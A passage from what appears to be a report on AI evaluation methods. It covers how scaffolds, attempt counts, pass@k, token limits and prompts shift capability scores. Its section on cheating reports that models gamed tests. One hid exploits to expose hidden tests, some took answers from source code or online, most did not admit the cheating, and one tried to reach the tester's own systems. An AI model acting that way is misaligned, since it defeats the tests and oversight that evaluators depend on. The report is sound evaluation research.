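The table gives the percentage of completed attempts that produced a right answer on the harder Level 2 questions.

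| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 52.9 | 25.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 75.5 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.0 | 84.9 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Starace predicted that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more between its best and worst scaffold on Level 1, and Haiku showed a gap of 23. The prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold did not hold overall. On Level 1 the gap shrank from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, but on Level 2 Opus had the largest gap of all, at 28 points. Starace also expected Planner-Actor-Rater to beat ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1, and this roughly held, but only for the Anthropic models. The last prediction, that planning first would help with questions about attached files, failed, although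 16 such questions were too few to test it well.

The 28-point gap mixes the effects of the loop and the tools, because ReAct had a web browser instead of the other two scaffolds' search tool, and had no text editor. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's models also ended many attempts, nearly all of them in the two planning scaffolds. Starace's 28-point figure excludes those attempts. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points.

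The two planning scaffolds shared the same tools, so comparing them avoids the first problem. Haiku did about twice as well with the rater as without it. Gemini did 11 points worse with the rater, a smaller difference that may be partly due to chance. An institute that chose between the two scaffolds by testing only one of these models would have picked the lower-scoring scaffold for the other.

Liu and Han make the best case that much of the reported scaffold effect is noise. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, and then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they compared two scaffolds running the same model twelve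 times, and in eight of those comparisons they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points.

There were exceptions, but they did not all favor the same scaffold. OpenCode, which had done badly with Qwen3.8-27B, beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks. Costs differed more consistently than scores. With one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest but did not perform detectably better.

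Liu and Han also calculated that a comparison on 45 tasks, with one run per scaffold, detects a true 13-point difference only about half the time. UK AISI's capture-the-flag suite has 71 tasks, so a government tester who tries two scaffolds once each could easily miss a large effect or report one that isn't there.

Noise can't account for every gap, though. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard for two scaffolds, one made for software repair and one for general use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialised scaffold and 34% in the general one, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. These scores appear to come from only 50 repairs, but reruns that flip 13% of outcomes don't produce 34-point gaps. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) points out that the leaderboard has only two scaffolds for each benchmark,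 which makes it less informative about scaffolds in general. Costs on the leaderboard also vary widely. On GAIA, one agent spent $2,828 to reach 28.5%, while another reached 57.6% for $1,686.

The scaffolds probably explain the difference between the two sets of findings. Liu and Han used finished products that many people use for this kind of work. A general-purpose scaffold, or one written for a single study, has had far less tuning. Government institutes often build their own pipelines, so their scaffolds may be closer to these less-tuned ones than to the products.

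### Whether better models need less help

The 2023 estimate that elicitation is worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute describes the models of that time, and there is reason to think that newer models gain less from scaffolds on familiar work. In Hu and colleagues' comparison of entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, OpenHands, a full-featured scaffold, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet. Higher scores leave less room for gains, but this explains only part of the drop, because OpenHands also raised the odds of success by 77% with the older model and by only 28% with the newer one.

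*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent scaffolds, found the same trend in published scores. The range across scaffolds was 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 4 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The survey compared results from different teams and grouped two versions of Opus together, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. But Claude Opus 5.5's scores also varied little in Liu and Han's controlled runs, where it solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 hard repairs with every scaffold.

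On less familiar work, the trend can reverse. Hu and colleagues ran ten models of varying strength on ProgramBench, and only the newest ones did consistently better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by 9.5 points with Qwen3.7-Max and by 7.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A strong model can use the extra features of a complicated scaffold, but they give a weak model more ways to go wrong. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained their models specifically on software repair, making the scaffold less important there. Tests of dangerous capabilities tend to use private tasks and long attacks, which are closer to this less familiar work, so it would be rash for an institute to assume that the next model it tests will need less elicitation than the last.

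### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent example of one model tested with two scaffolds comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation runs it, and no government institute uses it to decide whether a model is dangerous. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players, not just on the share of games it solves.

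In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model spent a long time reasoning about each move but made little progress. The scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and some short notes. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize has since seen an even larger effect.

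In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for Astra in two scaffolds. The Standard harness is the same for all providers and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, both features that OpenAI designed. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

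| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap between the adapter and the Standard harness ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The higher score also cost less to produce, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. ARC Prize changed both features at once, so we can't tell from its results how much of the gain came from the saved reasoning and how much from compaction.

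Press reports almost immediately and carelessly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. TNW, a technology news site, had published this comparison itself and corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. That is still a huge improvement over Sol, but a reader of the original comparison would have credited the new model with 37 points that came from the scaffold.

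Memory matters in long cyberattacks as well as in puzzle games. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 scores better with compaction on the company's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

A tester who compares several models has to choose between giving them all the same scaffold and giving each the one that suits it best. Part of the problem shows up when the score of model $M$ in scaffold $A$ is split into four terms:

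$$S(M, A) = \mu + \alpha_M + \beta_A + \gamma_{MA}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_M$ is how good the model is across scaffolds, $\beta_A$ is how good the scaffold is across models, and $\gamma_{MA}$ is how well the two fit each other. If models $X$ and $Y$ both run in scaffold $A$, the difference between their scores is

$$(\alpha_X - \alpha_Y) + (\gamma_{XA} - \gamma_{YA})$$

Testing models in the same scaffold cancels out the scaffold's overall quality, which is the reason to share one, but not how well it fits each model. Starace tested for these fit effects on a log-odds scale rather than in points and found them far too large to be chance. In the GAIA table, GPT-5.5 leads Gemini by 7 points in ReAct and trails it by 4 in planner-then-executor. With 86 questions neither lead is secure, but a tester who had run only one scaffold would have reported one of them as the result.

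The fit between model and scaffold matters most when a developer has trained the model to work with particular tools. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when they were run on another. Using the same scaffold for every model may still favour one trained with similar tools.

Giving each model its own best scaffold removes that penalty, but the score then reflects both the model and the engineering. A company with a large tools team will appear to have a better model. The developer's own scaffold also isn't always the best choice. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran 570 test cases both in scaffolds associated with each model family and in Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing framework. The DeepSeek model scored 4.4 points higher in its own scaffold than in Inspect, the GLM model scored 6.8 points lower, and the Claude, GPT and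 Qwen models showed no clear difference.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends different scaffolds for the two uses of a score set out earlier. For a controlled comparison, it advises using one shared scaffold, or a small set chosen in advance. For strong elicitation, it advises using the best set-up that a capable user could reasonably put together, and evaluators who then compare models should say that they are comparing whole systems.

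OpenAI has an interest in how people apply the distinction. It asks evaluators to test its models at least once in Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests Codex as a possible shared scaffold for comparing coding agents from different companies. Codex retains reasoning and uses compaction, as OpenAI's training does, so it probably suits OpenAI's models but might not suit a competitor's. But stronger elicitation also makes a model look more dangerous, which doesn't help OpenAI sell it. The advice to use strong elicitation for dangerous-capability tests seems sound regardless of who gives it, but one of the companies under comparison should not choose the shared scaffold.

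A small fixed set of scaffolds is a reasonable compromise. METR uses a few reusable ones for its time horizons, and it retested models when it moved to Inspect. ARC Prize now publishes clearly labelled scores from both of its harnesses. But if a tester runs several scaffolds and reports only the highest score, that score will be inflated by luck. Suppose a model's true score is the same in every scaffold and repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about the lowest figure that Liu and Han cite for SWE-bench Verified. The better of two runs will exceed the true score by 0.8 points on average, and the best of ten by 2.3. The error will usually be larger on a suite with fewer tasks. The tester can avoid this error by using the first runs only to pick the best scaffold, then running that scaffold again and reporting the new score.

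## Attempt counts and scoring rules

Testers run each task several times and then combine the results into a single score. The number of attempts ($k$ in the formula) and the scoring rule ($R$) can change that score more than switching scaffolds does.

### Three measures of the same attempts

Besides the mean success rate and pass@k, which needs only one success in $k$ attempts, testers can use a stricter measure, often written pass^k: the chance that all $k$ succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ each time and the attempts are independent, then

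$$\text{mean} = p, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

The table works these out for ten attempts.

| Chance per attempt | Mean (same as pass@1) | Pass@10 | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% | 35% |

Two testers who watch the same agent succeed a tenth of the time can therefore publish 10% and 65%.

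The strict measure matters to someone who relies on the agent every day. Schmid (2025), in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, gives the example of a customer support agent that fails one in three requests on average. It has a 96% chance of getting at least one of three requests right, but only a 30% chance of getting all three right. Pass@k matters for an attacker who can retry, since one success is enough and a hacker can usually tell when an attack has worked. But a failed attempt can set off an alarm and make the next attempt harder, so pass@k from an undefended test environment probably overstates an attacker's chances against a company that is watching for attacks.

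*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that most published results are means. A reader can't convert a mean over many tasks into either of the other measures. For example, one agent might always solve the same ten tasks out of 100 and never solve the rest, while another has a 10% chance at every task. Both have a mean of 10%. The first agent also scores 10% on both pass@10 and the strict measure, while the second scores 65% on pass@10 and almost zero on the strict measure.

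Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) raises this problem with a draft CAISI guideline, which treats the number of attempts as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment, informed in part by a study of 14 models by several of the same researchers, argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because only they can show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or fails unpredictably. Real agents do some of both. In the 2025 joint exercise, too, agents solved some tasks in one attempt and failed them in another.

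### Estimating pass@k

A tester never sees $p$, only that $c$ of $n$ attempts succeeded. The usual estimate of pass@k imagines drawing $k$ of those $n$ attempts at random. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible draws, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain nothing but failures, so

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With one success in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is $1 - 126/252 = 50\%$, because a random five of the ten attempts will include the successful one half the time. Putting $p = 0.1$ into the earlier formula would give only 41%. Over many repetitions of the test, that formula gives too low a value on average, but the estimator's average is correct. The same reasoning gives $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ as the estimate of the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed.

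A single estimate can be imprecise even when the method is right on average. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%, which puts pass@5 for that task between 1% and 95%. Ten failures in a row happen 35% of the time when the true rate is 10%, so zero successes don't prove the true rate is zero. Averaging over many tasks makes the overall estimate much more precise.

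The estimator needs at least $k$ attempts, and when $k = n$ it can only return 0% or 100% for each task. A tester who reports the share of tasks solved at least once, without fixing the number of attempts, will get higher scores by running more attempts. On easier capture-the-flag tasks, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, used ten attempts per task for older models and five for newer ones. It reported averages, so the difference affects only their precision. If it had counted tasks solved at least once, a task with a 10% success rate would have had a 65% chance of counting as solved for an older model and a 41% chance for a newer one.

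Inconsistent terminology also makes results harder to compare. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines "Pass@k" as the share of tasks solved at least once and calls pass rates the main statistic in its pre-deployment tests, but the April 2026 results are average success rates. Readers have to check which of these measures "pass rate" refers to.

As a compromise, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeds in at least two attempts, to rule out a lucky one-off. A model with a 10% chance of success on each of five attempts would meet this threshold only 8% of the time.

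Pass@k also gives the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers and each attempt makes one submission, ten wrong attempts have a 40% chance of being scored as a success. McFadyen and colleagues checked their automatic grader for Humanity's Last Exam against two stronger models and found one false acceptance among 2,186 wrong answers, so this problem barely affects their results on that benchmark. Checking a submitted flag against the correct one is even more reliable, unless the agent found the flag somewhere it wasn't meant to be.

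### What one attempt includes

The formulas assume one answer per attempt, but many testers let the agent submit several. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues on Humanity's Last Exam, six models' first submissions were right about 24% of the time on average. Counting any right answer within the attempt raised the models' average score to 42%. Splitting the same number of tokens over ten attempts, and counting a success in any of them, raised it to 61%.

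The gain from resubmitting ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Three submissions were enough for 90% of the gain on FrontierMath and HealthBench, while Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13. A limit of three submissions, like the one in *Beyond Success Rate*, would barely affect scores on some benchmarks but noticeably lower them on others.

Feedback changes the task more deeply, because an agent that learns whether each answer was right can keep searching until it finds the correct one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically clear effect on eventual success. McFadyen and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions because an agent that knows nothing could score 100% on four-option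 questions by trying each option, if it had four submissions and feedback.

Whether a test can fairly reveal if an attempt succeeded depends on the situation the test is meant to represent. Someone attacking a server finds out whether the exploit worked, but someone who asks a model an expert question usually has no reliable way to confirm the answer, so a score calculated as if they did is too high.

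Readers often can't tell which rule a tester used. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 28 omit the number of submissions allowed per attempt, and 34 omit the number of attempts per task.

### Attempts that hit a limit

The tester also needs a rule for attempts that run out of tokens or time. On TerminalBench with feedback, 65.8% of attempts in the same study succeeded, 21.0% ended because the agent kept repeating an answer, and 13.2% used up the token budget. Counting the last group as failures gives a success rate of 65.8%. Excluding them gives $65.8 / 86.8 = 75.8\%$, ten points higher. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 0.3% of attempts ran out of tokens, so the choice hardly matters.

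Counting attempts that hit the token limit as failures understates what the model can do with more tokens, but dropping them makes the test easier, because long tasks hit the limit first. For a capability estimate, it is better to count them as failures at that budget and publish how many there were, so readers can see how much a larger budget might change the score.

An equipment fault is different because it is not evidence about the model. When a single call to a model ran past 90 minutes, McFadyen and colleagues reran the whole attempt. This avoids both biases, provided the tester reruns every affected attempt, not just those with disappointing results.

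### The Last Ones

Whether to give partial credit is another scoring choice, and on a long task it can matter more than the others. UK AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" to test longer attacks than a capture-the-flag task allows. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The agent explores the network, steals credentials, moves from machine to machine and extracts data from a protected database. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, and it found that no model could finish with a budget below 30 million tokens.

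In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. UK AISI gave it ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, and it succeeded in three. It averaged 22 steps over all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview's ten attempts can be summarized as "first model to finish", "30%" or "22 of 32 steps", and each gives a different impression of its lead over Opus 4.6. It leads by 30% to zero in completed attempts and by 69% to 50% in average steps completed. Most of the lead in steps came from the three attempts that finished. They account for 96 of about 220 total steps, and the other seven averaged roughly 18 each, not much better than Opus 4.6.

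Whether a tester records a first completion also depends partly on the number of attempts. UK AISI ran several older models only five times at the full budget, plus further attempts that stopped at 10 million tokens, a budget at which no model has ever finished. A model with a true 30% completion rate would fail all five full-budget attempts 17% of the time, but all ten only 3% of the time if it had ten. Step counts depend less on the number of attempts and still distinguish between models that never finish, though they give every step equal weight regardless of difficulty.

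In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. The estimators above give very different figures for these counts.

| Measure | 3 of 10 (first Mythos Preview checkpoint, GPT-5.5) | 6 of 10 (newer Mythos Preview checkpoint) |
|---|---|---|
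| Completed at least once | yes | yes |
| Mean completion rate | 30% | 60% |
| Estimated pass@3 | 71% | 97% |
| Estimated chance that all three succeed | 0.8% | 17% |

Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show that the newer one is better at this range (Fisher's exact test gives $p = 0.37$). The newer checkpoint also finished UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, so the improvement is probably real. Anyone comparing "Mythos Preview" scores from two institutes would need to know which checkpoint each institute tested.

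### When the agent cheats

An agent can also reach the right answer in a way the tester didn't intend. METR (2026) found this in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had run in the same scaffold.

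The estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | far outside the suite's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Discarding looks like the cautious option, but it left METR with no data at all for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, when it may just have taken the easier route. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR fell back on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared,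 and on the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.)

METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Two testers who score cheating the same way could therefore get different time horizons because one wrote clearer instructions.

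UK AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, to check that cheating hasn't inflated them. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which UK AISI published in July 2026, says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating remains in those results. But it also reports that every model UK AISI checked tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from UK AISI's chart, which run from 7.8% of attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are lower bounds, because the automatic monitor can miss some cheating. When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

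Without such a review, a flag-matching scorer will accept a stolen answer. NIST reports that CAISI's transcript analysis of Cybench found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. Three cases hardly change an average over hundreds of attempts, but they can inflate a pass@k score more, because one stolen flag is enough to count a task as solved. If the three cases were on different tasks that GPT-5 never solved without cheating, they would raise its score on a 40-task benchmark by 7.5 percentage points.

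For a security test, though, marking cheating as a failure can discard useful evidence, because the success rate doesn't distinguish it from any other failed attempt. UK AISI once misconfigured a task so that no agent could solve it. The model under test tried to get into UK AISI's own evaluation systems by writing code and running it on an outside service, which set off a security alert.

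## The 2025 joint exercise: changing one setting at a time

In November 2024 the US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same question sets and got different scores. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore's first result was 89.9% and the US result was 96.4%. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the institutes shared code and logs and traced the differences to how each program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long it let the model reason. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The US institute, which spent more time on its prompts and asked the model to reason first, scored 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore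 and 73.3 for UK AISI.

An agent has many more settings than a model that answers one question at a time, and the Network's third exercise tried changing some of them one by one. The Network published the results at its Vancouver meeting in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The full report by Seah and colleagues is dated January 2026. The exercise aimed to improve testing methods rather than rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

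Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two agents in nine languages. On average across the languages, one agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour and disagreed with human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

### The set-up

UK AISI led the cybersecurity strand and ran the tests together with the EU AI Office and Australia. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The two models under test were both open-weight, and the report calls them Model E and Model F. Both attempted the 40 tasks of Cybench and the 79 tasks of Intercode, a much easier set of capture-the-flag exercises. The baseline was a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and access to bash and Python. Each institute then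 changed different settings:

- temperature, to 0.55, 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15;
- the token limit, to 5 million;
- the prompt, by adding an instruction to reason step by step, with or without a worked example;
- the tools, by taking away either bash or Python.

Each full run had 1,190 attempts per model. Only the prompt tests departed from the baseline. They used a temperature of 1.0 and were compared with a separate run at that temperature.

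Changing one setting at a time isolates that setting's effect, but only with the others at their baseline values. Model F, for example, gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts. A bigger budget might have helped it in combination with a prompt that kept it going, but the exercise did not test that combination. The institutes also divided the settings among themselves, so the results show how settings affect a score, not whether two institutes working separately would agree. (Singapore and South Korea later ran a test of that kind.)

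### More tokens

Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes, even though Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, the harder benchmark. Model F hit it in 19% of its failed Cybench attempts. There are no results for Model F on Cybench with 5 million tokens, so the finding for that benchmark comes from Model E alone.

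The exercise actually tested only two token limits. Seah and colleagues used completed attempts to simulate smaller limits, starting at 10,000 tokens. As in the capability curves described earlier, an attempt counted as a success at a smaller limit only if it had succeeded within that many tokens.

Both models' curves levelled off before 1 million tokens. On Intercode, Model F passed 50% with 125,000 tokens. On Cybench, both models had barely reached 5% at 150,000 tokens, and neither rose much above 10%.

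The simulation pooled runs from the 2.5-million and 5-million experiments. Pooling them would make the curve too flat above 2.5 million, because an attempt that the software stopped at 2.5 million counts as a failure at every higher limit. But the pooling can't explain the plateau below 1 million, and the real runs at 5 million also showed almost no gain.

This test could still easily have missed a small gain. With 400 attempts per run and a success rate near 10%, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 4 points between two runs. A true gain of 3 points on Cybench would fall within that range, even though it would mean almost a third more successes.

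### What the agents did with the tokens

The transcripts suggest why extra tokens were of so little use. The table combines automated checks of the baseline runs.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Failed Cybench attempts that hit the 2.5M limit | 81% | 19% |
| Attempts with the same tool call three or more times in a row | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Attempts with nearly identical reasoning in consecutive turns | 55.3% | 3.6% |
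| Failed attempts in which the agent gave up | under 10% | about 40% |
| Attempts with a call to a tool that did not exist | 2% | 33% |

Model E tended to repeat a plan that had failed, while Model F tended to quit. In one attempt, the agent wrote that it was giving up and tried to call the give_up tool, then did the same on the next turn, apparently because the call never took effect. Some of the apparent persistence in the token figures may therefore come from a problem with how the model and the scaffold handled tool calls.

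For the same reason, a plateau below 1 million tokens is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The curve flattens when an agent stops making progress, and these two agents stopped early. A model that abandons a dead end and tries something else can use a second million tokens, and by November 2025 UK AISI had models that kept improving up to 50 million. The choice of tasks may also have contributed to the plateau. Intercode tasks mostly took few tokens to solve, and most Cybench tasks were beyond both models at any budget in the test, so there were few tasks that either model could solve only with a larger budget. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models and other benchmarks may need a higher limit.

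### Prompts

Neither prompt change helped. The table gives mean success rates in percent at a temperature of 1.0. The report gives no mean for Model F on Cybench with the step-by-step prompt alone.

| | Original prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step with worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E, Intercode | 67.5 | 62.0 | 62.8 |
| Model F, Intercode | 56.5 | 55.6 | 50.8 |
| Model E, Cybench | 10.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
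| Model F, Cybench | 8.2 | n/a | 7.7 |

Scores fell in all seven comparisons. The two largest drops, 5.5 points for Model E and 5.7 for Model F, are slightly more than chance would usually produce with 790 attempts in each group. However, both new prompts were compared with the same run, so if that run scored high by chance, both would look worse. The safest reading is that the added instructions did not help these two models and may have hurt them on Intercode. Two prompt variations are also far too few to show that prompts in general don't matter.

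The prompts changed the models' behaviour. Model E wrote about 19 messages per successful attempt instead of 16. Model F gave up less often with the step-by-step prompt, in 30% to 33% of its failures, but it did not succeed more often.

### Tools

Removing the bash or Python tool lowered success rates slightly, with the largest drop for Model E without bash. The agents usually worked around the missing tool by running Python from the command line or shell commands from a Python script.

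They could do this because the institutes had removed the tools only from the scaffold, leaving Bash and Python installed in the sandbox. The prompt also still listed the missing tools, and the agents sometimes tried to call them. So the experiment tested how well an agent copes without convenient access to Bash and Python, not what it can do without a command line or a programming language. As a harder test, Seah and colleagues suggest uninstalling Python or blocking shell commands run from within it.

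The workarounds used a lot of tokens. Removing Python added 604 million tokens to Model E's Intercode run and 372 million to Model F's, or roughly 760,000 and 470,000 per attempt. The report also gives these increases as 13-fold and 120-fold, but the second multiple is hard to believe if it refers to total use. Model F would normally have used only about 3 million tokens across all 790 Intercode attempts. That is little more than a single attempt uses when it reaches the token limit, and Model F reached that limit about 4% of the time. The multiples may count only some kinds of tokens.

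Removing Python lowered the success rate only slightly, but that result depends on the high token limit. With a cap of 200,000 tokens, many of the agents might have run out before the workaround succeeded, and a tester might have found that removing Python lowered the success rate sharply.

### Attempts and temperature

Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks (57%) in some attempts but not others, and Model E did so for 39 (49%). Pass@10 counts each of these tasks as fully solved, even though the agent failed it at least once. Using pass@10 instead of the mean would therefore have raised Model F's Intercode score by at least 5.7 points and Model E's by at least 4.9, and probably by far more. Even these minimum increases are about as large as the biggest effect of any prompt in the exercise.

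The variation in success rates shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, and the report concludes that running ten attempts instead of five did not significantly reduce uncertainty. The levelling off is a doubtful guide to how many attempts to run, because the spread between attempts should settle at some value while the error in the average keeps falling with the square root of the number of attempts. For a fixed set of tasks, going from five attempts to ten cuts that error by about 29%.

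Temperature had the clearest effect, but the report contradicts itself about which model it affected. The detailed sections describe Model E as sensitive and Model F as steady, while the summary of key findings reverses them. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the summary's version.

The detailed version is almost certainly right, because the success rates, the statistical model and a separate study of tool calls all point to Model E. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while the number of distinct tool calls it made rose by about 142%, so it was evidently trying more unproductive ideas.

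The models' other sampling settings also provide a plausible mechanism. Model F could pick only from the 64 most likely next tokens, and only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities added up to at least 95%. Model E had neither limit, so a high temperature could lead it to very unlikely words. The comparison between the models therefore did not quite isolate the effect of temperature. Two testers who both report a temperature of 1.0 may also have given a model very different amounts of randomness if their other limits differed.

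### The statistical model

The exercise used HiBayES, a statistical framework from UK AISI, to estimate all these effects together. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) designed it for evaluations with few data points and several layers, such as repeated attempts at tasks from different benchmarks.

In outline, the version used here treats the number of successes $y$ in $n$ attempts by model $m$ at task $t$ as

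$$y \sim \text{Binomial}(n, \theta), \qquad \theta \sim \text{Beta}\big(p\varphi,\ (1-p)\varphi\big)$$

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_m + \tau_t + \beta \cdot x + \delta_m \cdot \text{temperature}$$

The success rate for a task, $\theta$, varies around an expected value $p$, and $\varphi$ controls how close to $p$ it stays. The expected value depends on the model ($\alpha_m$), the task and its benchmark ($\tau_t$), and the settings in $x$ (token limit, tools, prompt and temperature). The last term lets temperature affect each model differently.

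The model also partially pools information across tasks. If an agent solves a task in one of ten attempts but does well on the rest of the benchmark, the model estimates its success rate on that task at slightly above 10%. This makes estimates from few attempts less erratic. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods and found that hierarchical models of this kind gave the most stable estimates on an agent benchmark.

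The Beta distribution can represent tasks that an agent almost always passes or almost always fails. Luettgau and colleagues found this pattern on GAIA and describe it as common in agent tests. About half of the Intercode tasks didn't follow it, but the distribution can represent those too.

HiBayES estimated that the choice of benchmark mattered most. Model E tended to do better than Model F, though their intervals overlapped slightly. Higher temperatures lowered Model E's success rate, while prompts and tools had no significant effect.

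### How strong the null results are

Luettgau and colleagues treat a comparison as inconclusive if the two intervals partly overlap, and as evidence of equivalent performance if one interval lies entirely inside the other. The second rule needs care, since poor data can produce an interval wide enough to contain a narrow one. In the joint exercise, the intervals stayed wide even after ten attempts per task, especially when the analysis split the results by temperature, prompt or tools. A finding of "no significant effect" therefore does not rule out effects of several points.

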